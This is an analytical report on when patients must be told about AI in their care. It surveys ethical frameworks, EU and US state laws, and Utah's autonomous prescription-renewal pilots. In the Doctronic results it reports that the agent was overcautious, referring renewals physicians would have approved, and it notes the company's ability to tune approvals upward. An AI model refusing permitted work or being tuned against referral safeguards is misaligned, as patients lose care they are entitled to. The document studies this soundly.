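A hospital committee could reject an AI tool that nobody had tested on patients like the hospital's own, which would protect people who never read a leaflet. But the committee could not know that a particular patient objects to a company holding her scans. Somebody outside also has to be able to check the committee's work. If a hospital publishes its test results, patients who never read them, or would not understand them, still benefit when a journalist or researcher checks them.

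## Which uses of AI must be disclosed under current proposals and laws

A hospital with 30 AI tools must decide which to explain to a patient, which to mention and which to leave out. Ethicists and lawyers have proposed several ways to choose. Legislators have also written rules, partly because courts have hardly begun to apply older consent law to AI. These rules differ so much that a doctor may have to mention a tool in Texas but not in California.

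### Risk and the chance to act

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu published their framework in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. They think that telling patients about every tool would risk overwhelming them and eroding their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. A hospital should therefore consider how much physical harm a tool could do and whether patients could do anything with the information. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary that criticises the framework, describes how it works:

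1. The hospital rates the risk of physical harm that remains after human review. This depends on how risky the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm would be.
2. The hospital rates the patient's opportunity to act. She may be able to decline the tool, or she may behave differently once she knows about it.
3. If both ratings are high, the hospital asks for consent. If only one is high, it notifies her. If both are low, it does neither.

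Mello and her co-authors apply this to messages that AI drafts for patients. The remaining risk is usually low because a clinician checks the draft, but they still recommend notifying patients, because a patient who knows AI drafted the message "may be more likely to question something that seems odd". They also recommend notification for AI summaries of nursing notes, because a patient's daughter who knew about the AI might check the notes for mistakes and alert the next nurse.

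The framework can require one clinic to disclose AI-supported mammography but not another that uses the same software. In Grampian, two people read every mammogram and women could opt out of the software. The risk was low, but women had a real opportunity to act, so the framework requires notification. Suppose another clinic uses the same software but no longer offers a reading without it. The opportunity to act is now also rated low, unless women could use the information in some other way, such as by getting a second opinion elsewhere. The clinic then need not tell them about the software, even though withdrawing the alternative did not make it any safer.

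Computer-read electrocardiograms are harder to classify. In the Swedish study, 12 of the 988 patients (about 1.2%) started anticoagulants they did not need, even after doctors had reviewed the program's diagnoses. Patients who knew about the program could also have asked for a cardiologist's opinion before taking the drug. A hospital that rated both factors high would have to ask for consent to a program it had never mentioned. Another hospital might consider 1.2% low and only notify patients, since neither factor has a set threshold for "high".

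The laboratory software that releases potassium results, if it counts as AI, scores low on both factors because a doctor interprets the result and the patient can't ask to have her potassium measured by hand. The framework covers only tools with human oversight, so it excludes the prescription-renewal agent.

### Three other proposals

*An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices* (Rose and Shapiro, 2024) uses the same three outcomes but five criteria: how autonomous the AI is, how far it departs from standard practice, whether it interacts directly with patients, how much clinical risk it introduces, and how much administrative work disclosure would create. Hospitals use a scoring system to decide how much consent a tool needs, according to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI*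 (2024).

Two of these criteria could reduce disclosure as AI spreads. Once most hospitals use a tool, it departs less from standard practice, so hospitals might no longer have to notify patients about it, even if patients still know nothing about it. The administrative work of disclosure also increases with the number of tools. Rose told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that obtaining consent can interfere with good care and that long explanations can confuse patients and make them anxious. That is a sensible reason to avoid 30 consent forms, but it also gives hospitals a stronger case for saying less about each tool as they use more AI.

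*When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* (Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, *Swiss Medical Weekly*) argues that doctors generally have no duty to mention AI decision support, though they may choose to. Specific consent is necessary if AI makes the decision, if its use deviates from standard practice, or if the hospital sends the patient's data to an outside company. The last requirement comes from data protection law and is not specific to AI.

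For example, they would let an anaesthetist use, without asking the patient, a monitor that estimates how deeply she is unconscious, because the anaesthetist still chooses the dose. They would require her explicit consent for a system that sets the dose itself. They would also require it for a program that predicts from a normal electrocardiogram that she will develop atrial fibrillation. Her doctor has never seen the abnormal rhythm and cannot verify the prediction, but may prescribe lifelong anticoagulants because of it.

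On this reasoning, an ordinary electrocardiogram program needs no specific consent, because the doctor can compare its diagnosis with the tracing. But the Swedish doctors could have made that comparison and often accepted the program's mistakes anyway. A rule based on what doctors can check will miss cases where they don't check or check badly.

Shaw and colleagues also think that once AI is the accepted medical standard, patients may consent to it implicitly, as they do to the technology in a CT scan. This is the argument from ordinary use, and it has the same weakness if "accepted" means accepted by doctors. They add that patients should perhaps be told when AI could provide better care but the hospital is not using it.

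*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) calls for some disclosure to patients in every case. The lowest level is a written notice, for example on a website or in general patient materials. The next is assent, in which staff tell the patient about the AI and she agrees, much as she would before a nurse puts in a drip. Only high-risk systems, and some cases in which refusing AI would be risky, require a full discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives.

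They place ambient scribes at the level of assent. A scribe records sensitive conversations, and its mistakes can stay in the patient's record and affect her later care. If she refuses, the doctor writes the notes and she is no worse off. If a chatbot had been shown to make psychotherapy for depression more effective, the patient could still refuse it, but the clinician would first have to discuss what she might lose.

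The proposal draws on interviews with 20 members of patient and family advisory councils in one American hospital network. In a survey beforehand, members rated their agreement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care at an average of 4.48 out of 5, but their agreement that patients should be able to opt out at only 3.33. Almost all were white and most had degrees, so they may not represent other patients. Still, the scores suggest that some people want to know about AI even when they don't insist on being able to refuse it, and Mello's framework could fail to account for this.

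The table applies the four proposals to the running cases. Most entries are inferences from the published criteria.

| | Mello and co-authors | Rose and Shapiro | Shaw and colleagues | Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood analyser | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | General notice |
| Electrocardiogram | Depends on how many errors doctors miss | Nothing or notification | Nothing, if the doctor can check it | General notice, or assent if doctors rely on it too much |
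| Mammography read by radiologists | Notification if women can decline | Probably notification | Nothing, unless data leave the hospital | General notice or assent |
| Drafted message | Notification | Probably notification | Nothing, unless data leave the hospital | General notice or assent |
| Renewal agent without a doctor's review | Not covered | Consent | Consent | Consent |

All three proposals that cover autonomous agents recommend that patients be asked about them. The proposals differ mainly on clinician-supervised tools, the kind hospitals use most.

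### Can hospitals assess their own tools?

The commentary from Stanford Law School argues that Mello's framework depends on three doubtful assumptions, including that human review catches errors. Mello and her co-authors acknowledge that reviewers may be too busy, may trust the machine too much or may not know its weaknesses. If so, some tools that the hospital considers safe enough to leave undisclosed will be unsafe.

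A hospital's rating of the same software could depend on which radiologists are working that day. In a mammography study described in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, when the software suggested a wrong category, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to below 20%, and very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time. If software gives a wrong suggestion for 5 in every 100 mammograms, 1 mistake gets through when radiologists correct 80% of them, almost 3 when they correct 45.5%, and 4 when they correct 20%.

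The commentary also questions how much patients can do with a notice. Mello and her co-authors worry that hospital patients already have too much information to absorb, yet they expect the daughter to find mistakes in her mother's nursing notes. To do that, she would need time, access to the record and enough medical knowledge to recognise a mistake. The critic argues that a notice gives her more agency than silence would, but less than the framework assumes.

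The remaining assumption is that hospitals can assess the risks. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of health-care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal process for approving AI before using it. A hospital that can't assess a tool may be tempted to conclude that it needn't tell patients about it, because that conclusion requires no further work.

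The critic argues that experience with privacy law shows people can't protect themselves by reading notices. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon calculated in 2008 that an average American would need about 30 working days a year to read the privacy policies she encountered. The critic would rather have competent institutions evaluate AI on patients' behalf, but accepts that health care does not yet have suitable ones.

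Much of this counts against notices in general, not just Mello's rule for choosing them. If a radiologist misses the software's mistakes and the hospital hasn't measured them, telling patients about the software won't help them judge the risk. As Spector-Bagdady and London argue, the hospital needs evidence that a tool is safe before it considers what to ask patients.

The argument about overload is also weaker than it seems, because a patient who could not absorb 30 descriptions at admission might still notice one line at the top of a message she is already reading. The label can help even if many patients don't check reliably. Suppose staff send 1,000 AI-drafted messages and miss mistakes in 20 of them. If patients question 4 of the 20 without a label and 6 with one, they catch two more mistakes, and adding the label takes very little effort. These numbers are invented, but a clinic could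 measure the real ones.

Hospitals' lack of expertise is a more serious problem, but it would matter less if they treated every tool as high-risk until they had measured how many errors got past their own staff. A hospital that didn't know would then disclose more instead of less. Mello and her co-authors also want hospitals to involve patients in governing AI and to be open about using it, even for tools in the "neither" category, where they owe individual patients no notice.

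In an article that the Greenwall Foundation quotes, Glenn Cohen and co-authors warn that many rural hospitals might not have the resources for an independent bias audit. Unless someone else did the audit for it, such a hospital would have to keep telling patients about AI tools that a richer hospital could safely leave undisclosed.

### European laws and their exemptions

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that interact directly with people, including chatbots, agents and voice assistants, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. The company that provides the system must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, makes an exception where this is "obvious" to somebody "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", taking into account the circumstances and context.

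The European Commission has issued guidelines on this exemption. They interpret it narrowly, according to William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and links to all the translations.

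This exemption could widen as people get used to AI, but familiarity with AI does not always make it obvious when one is talking to it. Suppose a clinic's phone line has always had a human receptionist, and AI now answers half the calls in a natural voice. A caller may know that clinics use AI and still be unable to tell whether she has reached it. She could reasonably assume she had only if AI answered nearly every call. Better voices also make AI harder to recognise, so the exemption could shrink for a time even as AI becomes more common.

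Article 50(1) does not cover software that reads mammograms or electrocardiograms, because patients don't interact with it. It probably also doesn't cover a message that AI drafts and a nurse edits and sends, since the patient is corresponding with the clinic's staff.

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. This right has exceptions, for instance where a person explicitly consents, but they come with safeguards such as a right to have a human intervene. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

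Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that decision support may not count as solely automated if a clinician is meaningfully involved. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company made an automated decision when it calculated a credit score on which a lender then relied heavily. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply if a doctor approved every renewal an AI recommended without considering any of them. A change in patients' expectations would not affect whether Article 22 applies, because the article does not refer to those expectations.

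Italy has the broadest disclosure requirement. Article 7 of its Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to know whenever AI is used in their care. It does not exempt AI that is obvious, or AI whose work a clinician has checked. Read literally, it covers even a program that suggests a diagnosis from an electrocardiogram. The article does not let patients veto the use of AI, and it leaves medical decisions to doctors.

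The EU's AI Act will also require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. These include systems that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The EU has postponed the rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices until August 2028. The postponement did not affect Article 50(1).

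### American state laws

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. The message must include instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that AI generated it. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as any message that a licensed or certified health-care provider has read and reviewed.

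That exemption gives clinics a reason to have somebody check what AI writes, which may protect patients better than a disclaimer would. But it conflicts with Mello's framework, which recommends notifying patients about AI-drafted messages even though clinicians review them. Under the exemption, a patient may still mistakenly believe that her doctor wrote the message. Clinics also can't easily show how carefully someone reviewed a draft. A nurse who approves 40 drafts an hour has 90 seconds for each, including time to read the patient's question and look up her record.

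Texas requires disclosure even when a human reviews the AI's output. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations, but they must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use AI. A radiologist who uses AI software to help diagnose cancer must therefore tell her patients, even if she reads every mammogram herself.

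A broader Texas law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect in January 2026. Providers who use AI in relation to a health-care service or treatment must disclose it by the day they first provide the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The Act requires disclosure even when it would be obvious to a reasonable consumer that she was interacting with AI, whereas the EU exempts such cases. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that patients never interact with, because the notice it describes is about interaction.

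Utah, by contrast, has narrowed its disclosure requirement. Since 2025, doctors and other regulated professionals there have had to disclose generative AI in advance only in high-risk interactions. An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health data, and gives personal advice, such as medical advice, that somebody could reasonably rely on for an important decision. Ordinary businesses still have to disclose AI only when a customer clearly asks.

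Under the narrower rule, a doctor's chatbot that booked appointments would probably need no advance notice, but one that advised patients about chest pain would. The agent that renews prescriptions must identify itself anyway under the terms of its pilot programme. Utah's change shows that legislators can withdraw a duty to disclose AI within about a year of introducing it. Utah's legislators based the change on which interactions they considered important, not on a finding that patients had come to expect AI.

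Some states require consent. Since August 2025, for example, therapists in Illinois who record or transcribe a session have had to tell the client in writing and obtain consent before using AI to support their work. This requirement is much more demanding than a disclaimer, but it covers only a small part of health care.

### New laws in 2026

Legislators have proposed dozens of bills on AI in health care, including some on disclosure. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) lists laws on AI use, patient consent and bias in states including California and Rhode Island.

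California's governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. From January 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when they use AI decision support. These providers may not let AI perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, as CalMatters explains. A clinic could not, for example, let an AI agent renew prescriptions unless a licensed professional made the decision.

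The duty to preserve doctors' judgement weakened as the bill progressed. In April, the bill would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision support, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). By July, it would only have required them to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals kept the ability to use their own judgement, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The later requirement is weaker partly because a doctor can keep that ability but rarely use it.

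SB 503, which also takes effect in January 2027, deals with bias. Developers must tell hospitals what kinds of data they used to train a decision-support system, how they tested it, what its known risks are and how to monitor it. Hospitals and developers must both take reasonable steps to reduce biased effects. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* predicts that hospitals will welcome the information, because developers are generally unwilling to provide it.

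Neither law, as these summaries describe them, requires anyone to tell patients about AI. SB 503 could still improve disclosure, because a hospital can't rate a tool's risk, or warn the patients for whom it works badly, unless the developer has told the hospital about the tool's weaknesses. The law addresses part of the problem that Mello's critic identified, though someone at the hospital still has to understand the documents.

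Other states also have laws about who decides. Washington's SB 5395 requires a qualified health professional to make the final decision when an insurer denies care, and Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to use their own medical judgement instead of relying on AI recommendations, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* reports that California has had a similar rule since January 2025. Patients benefit from these laws even if they never learn that their insurer uses AI.

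### Are the duties growing?

More places require disclosure than did two years ago. The EU, Italy and Texas have all introduced disclosure requirements since the summer of 2025, and more EU requirements are still to come. But most of these laws cover only some uses of AI, and Utah's now covers fewer than it did at first. California's newest laws focus on keeping clinicians in charge and reducing bias rather than on informing patients.

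When AI drafts a reply about a potassium result and a nurse reads it before sending, disclosure requirements vary by jurisdiction. In Italy, the patient has a right to know about the AI. In California, the nurse's review removes the need for a disclaimer. In Utah, the clinic probably doesn't have to give advance notice because the patient is not interacting with AI. In Texas, the answer may depend on how courts read the broader of the two laws. The message and the risk are the same everywhere, so these differences come from legislators' choices about what disclosure is for.

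The exemptions will also respond differently as AI becomes familiar:

| Law | When people must be told | What removes the duty | Likely effect of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | They interact directly with AI | The interaction is obvious | Widens the exemption, unless AI becomes harder to recognise |
| GDPR, Article 22 and related duties | AI alone makes a significant decision | Meaningful human involvement | None in law, but staff may check less carefully |
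| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | AI is used in their care | No exemption for obvious or reviewed AI | None |
| California, AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a clinical message | A licensed or certified provider reviews it | None in law, but reviews may become hasty |
| Texas, both laws | AI is used in diagnosis or care | No exemption for obvious AI in the broader law, or for reviewed AI in SB 1188 | None |
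| Utah, after 2025 | The interaction is high-risk, or a customer asks | The interaction is low-risk and nobody asks | Customers may be more likely to ask |

Only the EU's exemption for obvious interactions depends directly on what the public knows, as the argument from honesty does. An exemption for human review depends on what staff do, and it may become less justified as they grow used to AI. A nurse who has seen 500 good AI drafts may read the next one less carefully than the first. California's law would still exempt the message if she reviewed it, although her review would protect the patient less.

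Under Utah's rule for ordinary businesses, someone who suspects that a company's assistant is a machine can ask and must get a truthful answer, but the rule does little for people who never suspect it. In the Pew survey, 37% of American adults thought no health-care provider had ever used AI in their care. If people are equally confident about the companies they deal with, many will not think to ask.

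## Disclosure when an autonomous AI agent acts

Many disclosure rules assume that somebody checks an AI system's output before it affects a patient. In 2025, Mello and her co-authors did not consider autonomous agents because they were rare. By October 2026, Utah had approved five pilots in which AI could eventually renew or prescribe medicines, or plan treatment, without a clinician approving each decision.

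### What changes when nobody approves each step

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure asks an agent to renew her lisinopril. The laboratory software that released her potassium result applied rules that staff could read, and it would handle the same result the same way tomorrow. The agent decides what to do next based on what she has told it so far. If she mentions a cough, it may ask how long she has had it, or pass her to a doctor. The company can tell her the limits on the agent's actions, but it can't predict exactly what the agent will do.

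An agent may also work across several systems, such as a pharmacy database and a patient's records, and carry a mistake from one into the next. If it got each of eight steps right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right only about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). A clinician who approved each step could stop a mistake early, but one who sees only the final order has to rely on the information the agent collected.

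A company can change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or interface. In the proposal attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic said it would regularly update its clinical guidelines and safety settings and use clinical outcomes to train the AI. A patient who has renewed her prescription through the agent three times may have her fourth request decided by a different version of it.

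When a doctor uses AI for decision support, the patient relies on the doctor's judgement, even if the software influenced it. When Cohen compares AI to a journal article, he assumes that a doctor has read the article and made up her own mind. No doctor does this when an autonomous agent treats the patient, so the cases about substitute surgeons are a closer analogy.

### How the Doctronic pilot works

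Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. It covers about 190 common medicines, including lisinopril, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and some anticoagulants, but no controlled drugs or injections. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

The patient creates an account, proves her identity through an outside company and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks a national prescription database and refers her to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks why she takes the medicine, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new health problems. It also asks what other medicines she takes and whether she has had the right lab tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the agent sends her pharmacy an order marked as coming from an AI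 system, and if they don't, a doctor takes over.

Before any of this, she must acknowledge the notice about generative AI. The notice must also include Doctronic's name and contact details, an exact explanation of how the company will use and share her data, and instructions for complaining to the state. She also consents to take part, so the pilot combines notification with specific consent.

The agreement's list of disclosures does not include whether a doctor will check her order before the pharmacy receives it. The answer depends on the phase of the pilot:

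| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. So a woman's blood pressure tablets could go out before a doctor looked at the order, while her antidepressant still needed a doctor's approval first. The required notice would be the same for both.

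The prescription itself might also mislead her, because every order carries a licensed physician's name. The office explains that physicians approve each refill either directly or through a protocol they set for the AI. A pharmacist can see from the name who is answerable, but the patient may suppose that this doctor considered her case. In the later phases, the doctor usually would not have done so by the time she collects her tablets. One sentence in the notice saying whether and when a doctor reviews renewals of her medicine would correct this.

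### Early results and the medical board's objection

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the agent's work during the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The physicians thought the agent was right to refer 69% of the cases it declined to renew and overcautious about the rest.

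In every 1,000 requests, then, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither physician would accept. It would refer the other 280 patients, about 87 of them unnecessarily. These figures come from a small sample. The physicians also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important.

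About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that no disagreement between the agent and the physicians had carried more than minor-to-moderate risk. It did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

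In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) emphasised that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That was a good defence of phase one, but it can't justify phases two and three, which remove that review.

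The state tightened the terms by removing two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list and setting up a working group with the board. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewal decisions. A patient who had read those terms might have decided that complaining about a harmful renewal was pointless.

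In March, the article that Stanford Law School summarises criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. Utah has since started an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board. Federal oversight is less clear. Perrone reported in July that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. Pruski argues for dropping specific consent on the assumption that regulators have evaluated the technology, so patients would need to know whether the FDA has evaluated Doctronic's.

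Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state.

### The other pilots

Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company's agreement requires physicians to agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's reported 91% is well below both targets, though the two companies may count disagreements differently.

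In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). In two of them, August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Neither had begun by 8 October (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

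The remaining company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewing prescriptions. Its system assesses adults with acne from facial images and structured clinical data, then chooses a cream or gel from a set of approved treatments. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Physicians will approve every prescription at first, later review prescriptions after they are issued, and eventually check only a sample. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

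*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah's two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. Their participation may make such agents more familiar.

### Is a renewal a medical decision?

If renewing a prescription is much like dispensing it, the agent resembles a pharmacy's dispensing robot, which patients seldom hear about. But if renewal is a medical decision, the agent has taken over part of a doctor's job.

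The agent's role is arguably comparable to dispensing, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the dose, and the agent can't change either. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and most other states have similar rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says that doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. A patient whose doctor spends ten seconds on her request may get a more thorough review from the agent.

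The medical board replies that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a dose may need adjusting, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the medicine may have stopped working. Patients who keep refilling without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. A renewal also often prompts a visit at which the doctor notices something else. The state's own announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), described the agent as taking part in "medical decision-making".

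The pilot's results support the board. The agent declined 28% of renewal requests, and physicians agreed with about 69% of those refusals, so roughly 19 in every 100 requests needed a doctor's attention. That number would be close to zero if renewal only meant supplying what a doctor had already chosen.

Emergency refills are also a weaker precedent than they appear. A pharmacist gives one to tide a patient over, whereas the agent may renew a prescription for 90 days. The office concedes that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment the pilot covers. The prescription database shows which medicines the woman has collected, but it does not reliably show her potassium level, which lisinopril can raise. The agent also cannot take her blood pressure. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a commentator who, using lisinopril as the example, points out that a pharmacist could.

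Renewal is therefore a medical decision, though an easy one for many patients. Even someone who thinks renewal is more like dispensing should want a notice, for the same reasons some states require one when a different pharmacy fills a prescription.

### Agents that do more than renew

Suppose the agent could also raise the woman's dose from 10 to 20 mg. Utah forbids this, but it is an obvious next step. The higher dose might lower her risk of a stroke but make her dizzy when she stands up. Some patients would accept the dizziness and others wouldn't, so the argument from autonomy becomes strong, though it is fairly weak for an unchanged prescription. She would need to hear about the dizziness whether a doctor or the agent chose the dose. If the agent chose it, she would also need to know that no doctor had weighed the dizziness against her own circumstances, such as a recent fall.

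Suppose the agent negotiates with her insurer, which won't pay for a newer drug but offers to cover a cheaper one. The agent may have to reveal parts of her medical history, and it may accept an offer she would have rejected. She should know what it is allowed to disclose and agree to on her behalf, and who pays the company that runs it. If the insurer pays that company, she has the same reason for concern as the patient in *Moore*, whose doctor had a financial interest in his cells. The insurer's employee also needs to know whether the agent has authority to accept an offer.

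The agent might also phone the woman's daughter to ask whether her mother is taking her tablets. The woman can let the agent share her own information, but she can't consent on her daughter's behalf to a conversation with a machine. The argument from ordinary use doesn't apply here either, because the daughter isn't a patient and has given no general consent to care that could cover the call. The agent should identify itself as an AI at the start, explain whom it is calling for, and offer her a way to speak to a person.

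Utah's agreement already protects pharmacists, one group of people who did not choose to deal with the agent. They must be able to see that a renewal came from AI, and they can refer it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts. The label is useful because they can act on it. A daughter who could only listen or hang up would have less protection.

When an AI agent acts without human review, some reasons for disclosure become stronger, but not all. The right to refuse becomes a stronger reason because even its weak version now applies, and in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply too. Honesty becomes more important wherever a doctor's name or a natural voice suggests that a person is involved. But the argument from risk still depends on measured results. An agent that asks every question every time could be safer than a tired doctor with 60 requests in her queue. It could also repeat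 one mistake in thousands of renewals before anyone noticed, so a low average error rate would not be enough to show that it is safer.

### Consent to each action, consent to a scope, or notice

It makes more sense for a company to ask the patient separately about actions that are hard to undo or that depend on her preferences, such as accepting an insurer's offer or sending someone her psychiatric notes, than to ask her to approve everything the agent does. If she takes four medicines and renews each every 90 days, she makes about 16 requests a year and could easily confirm each one. But if every renewal involved ten steps, she would face 160 prompts and would probably stop reading them. Her approval would not replace a doctor's either, because she can't tell whether two drugs interact.

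She could instead agree once to a defined scope. For example, she might let the agent renew lisinopril at 10 mg up to three times in the next year, read her pharmacy record and latest potassium result, and contact only her doctor and pharmacy. The agent would have to stop and refer her if her dose, her health or her other medicines changed. This is far better than asking her to let AI "manage my blood pressure", because people consent to an action as it is described to them, and that description could cover almost anything.

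Consent to a scope should expire, because she may forget what she agreed to, and she should be able to withdraw it without losing her medicine. She also needs to understand the main risks and alternatives, as Dougherty argues for consent in general. A short list of permissions is easier to understand than an account of how the agent works, but it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong.

The least demanding option is a notice with a way to reach a person. It suits the daughter and the pharmacist, who can't sensibly agree to a scope in advance, and it may be enough for patients once a task is well established. It only works if somebody answers in time. The woman has no real choice if her tablets run out tomorrow and a doctor will call her in three days. Nolla's patients can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

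That route may become harder to keep open as agents take on more patients. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Perrone that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can now. Suppose one doctor is responsible for 5,000 people who each renew four medicines every 90 days, and the agent refers 28% of requests, as in the pilot. The doctor would receive about 90 referrals every working day, which would take seven and a half hours at five minutes each.

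The company could shorten that queue by making the agent refer fewer patients. The Utah office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by doing this. But physicians' time costs money, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Patients should therefore be able to reach a doctor without the agent deciding whether they need one.

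For patients, consent to a narrow scope of action is the best starting point while agents are new. Patients can make the decision when they have time for it, and everyone has a clear test of whether the agent has exceeded that scope.

### What record could end disclosure for one task

Suppose Doctronic wanted to stop giving a notice with each renewal of a lisinopril prescription when the dose is unchanged and the patient is an adult who has had normal potassium and blood pressure results in the past year. This group of renewals is narrow enough to study. What would the company have to show?

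It would need evidence about errors that doesn't come only from agreement with its own physicians. Independent doctors could interview a random sample of patients afresh, with their full medical records, and compare their decisions with the agent's. That would reveal questions the agent should have asked. Researchers would also have to follow patients long enough to see whether any came to harm.

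The sample would have to be large. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* renewals, they can be 95% confident that the true rate, *p*, is below roughly 3/*n*, because the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5% at about that rate. If the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's original first two phases had one renewal each and reviewers found no serious errors, they could conclude only that the rate was below about 1 in 400. To show that the agent's serious errors were no more frequent than the clinically important ones in Flynn's pharmacy study (about 1 in 900), reviewers would need to check about 2,700 renewals and find no serious errors. If they checked a random 10%, the agent would have to process about 27,000.

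Doctors' prescription renewals would be a better benchmark than pharmacies' dispensing, since the agent is taking over a decision that doctors make. The office acknowledges that good national data on how carefully doctors review renewals is limited. Someone would have to collect it, ideally by randomly assigning similar patients to the agent or to ordinary care.

Safety would remove only the risk-based reason for the notice. Before the notice could end, a survey would also have to find that patients already expected AI to make this decision without a doctor, and knew that the doctor named on the prescription might not have seen their request. Patients who wanted a doctor would still need to be able to get one. Even then, the company could drop only the notice with each renewal. It should keep its public information, mark the renewal as AI-made in the patient's record, and answer truthfully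 if the patient asks.

### What should bring disclosure back

When a company changes the model, it should restore the notice unless it can show that the old evidence still applies. Laboratories can rerun stored control samples after an update, but an agent is harder to test this way. The new version's questions may differ from the old one's, and the stored conversation won't contain the patient's answers to them. Tests with simulated patients could help, and doctors could then review real renewals for another period.

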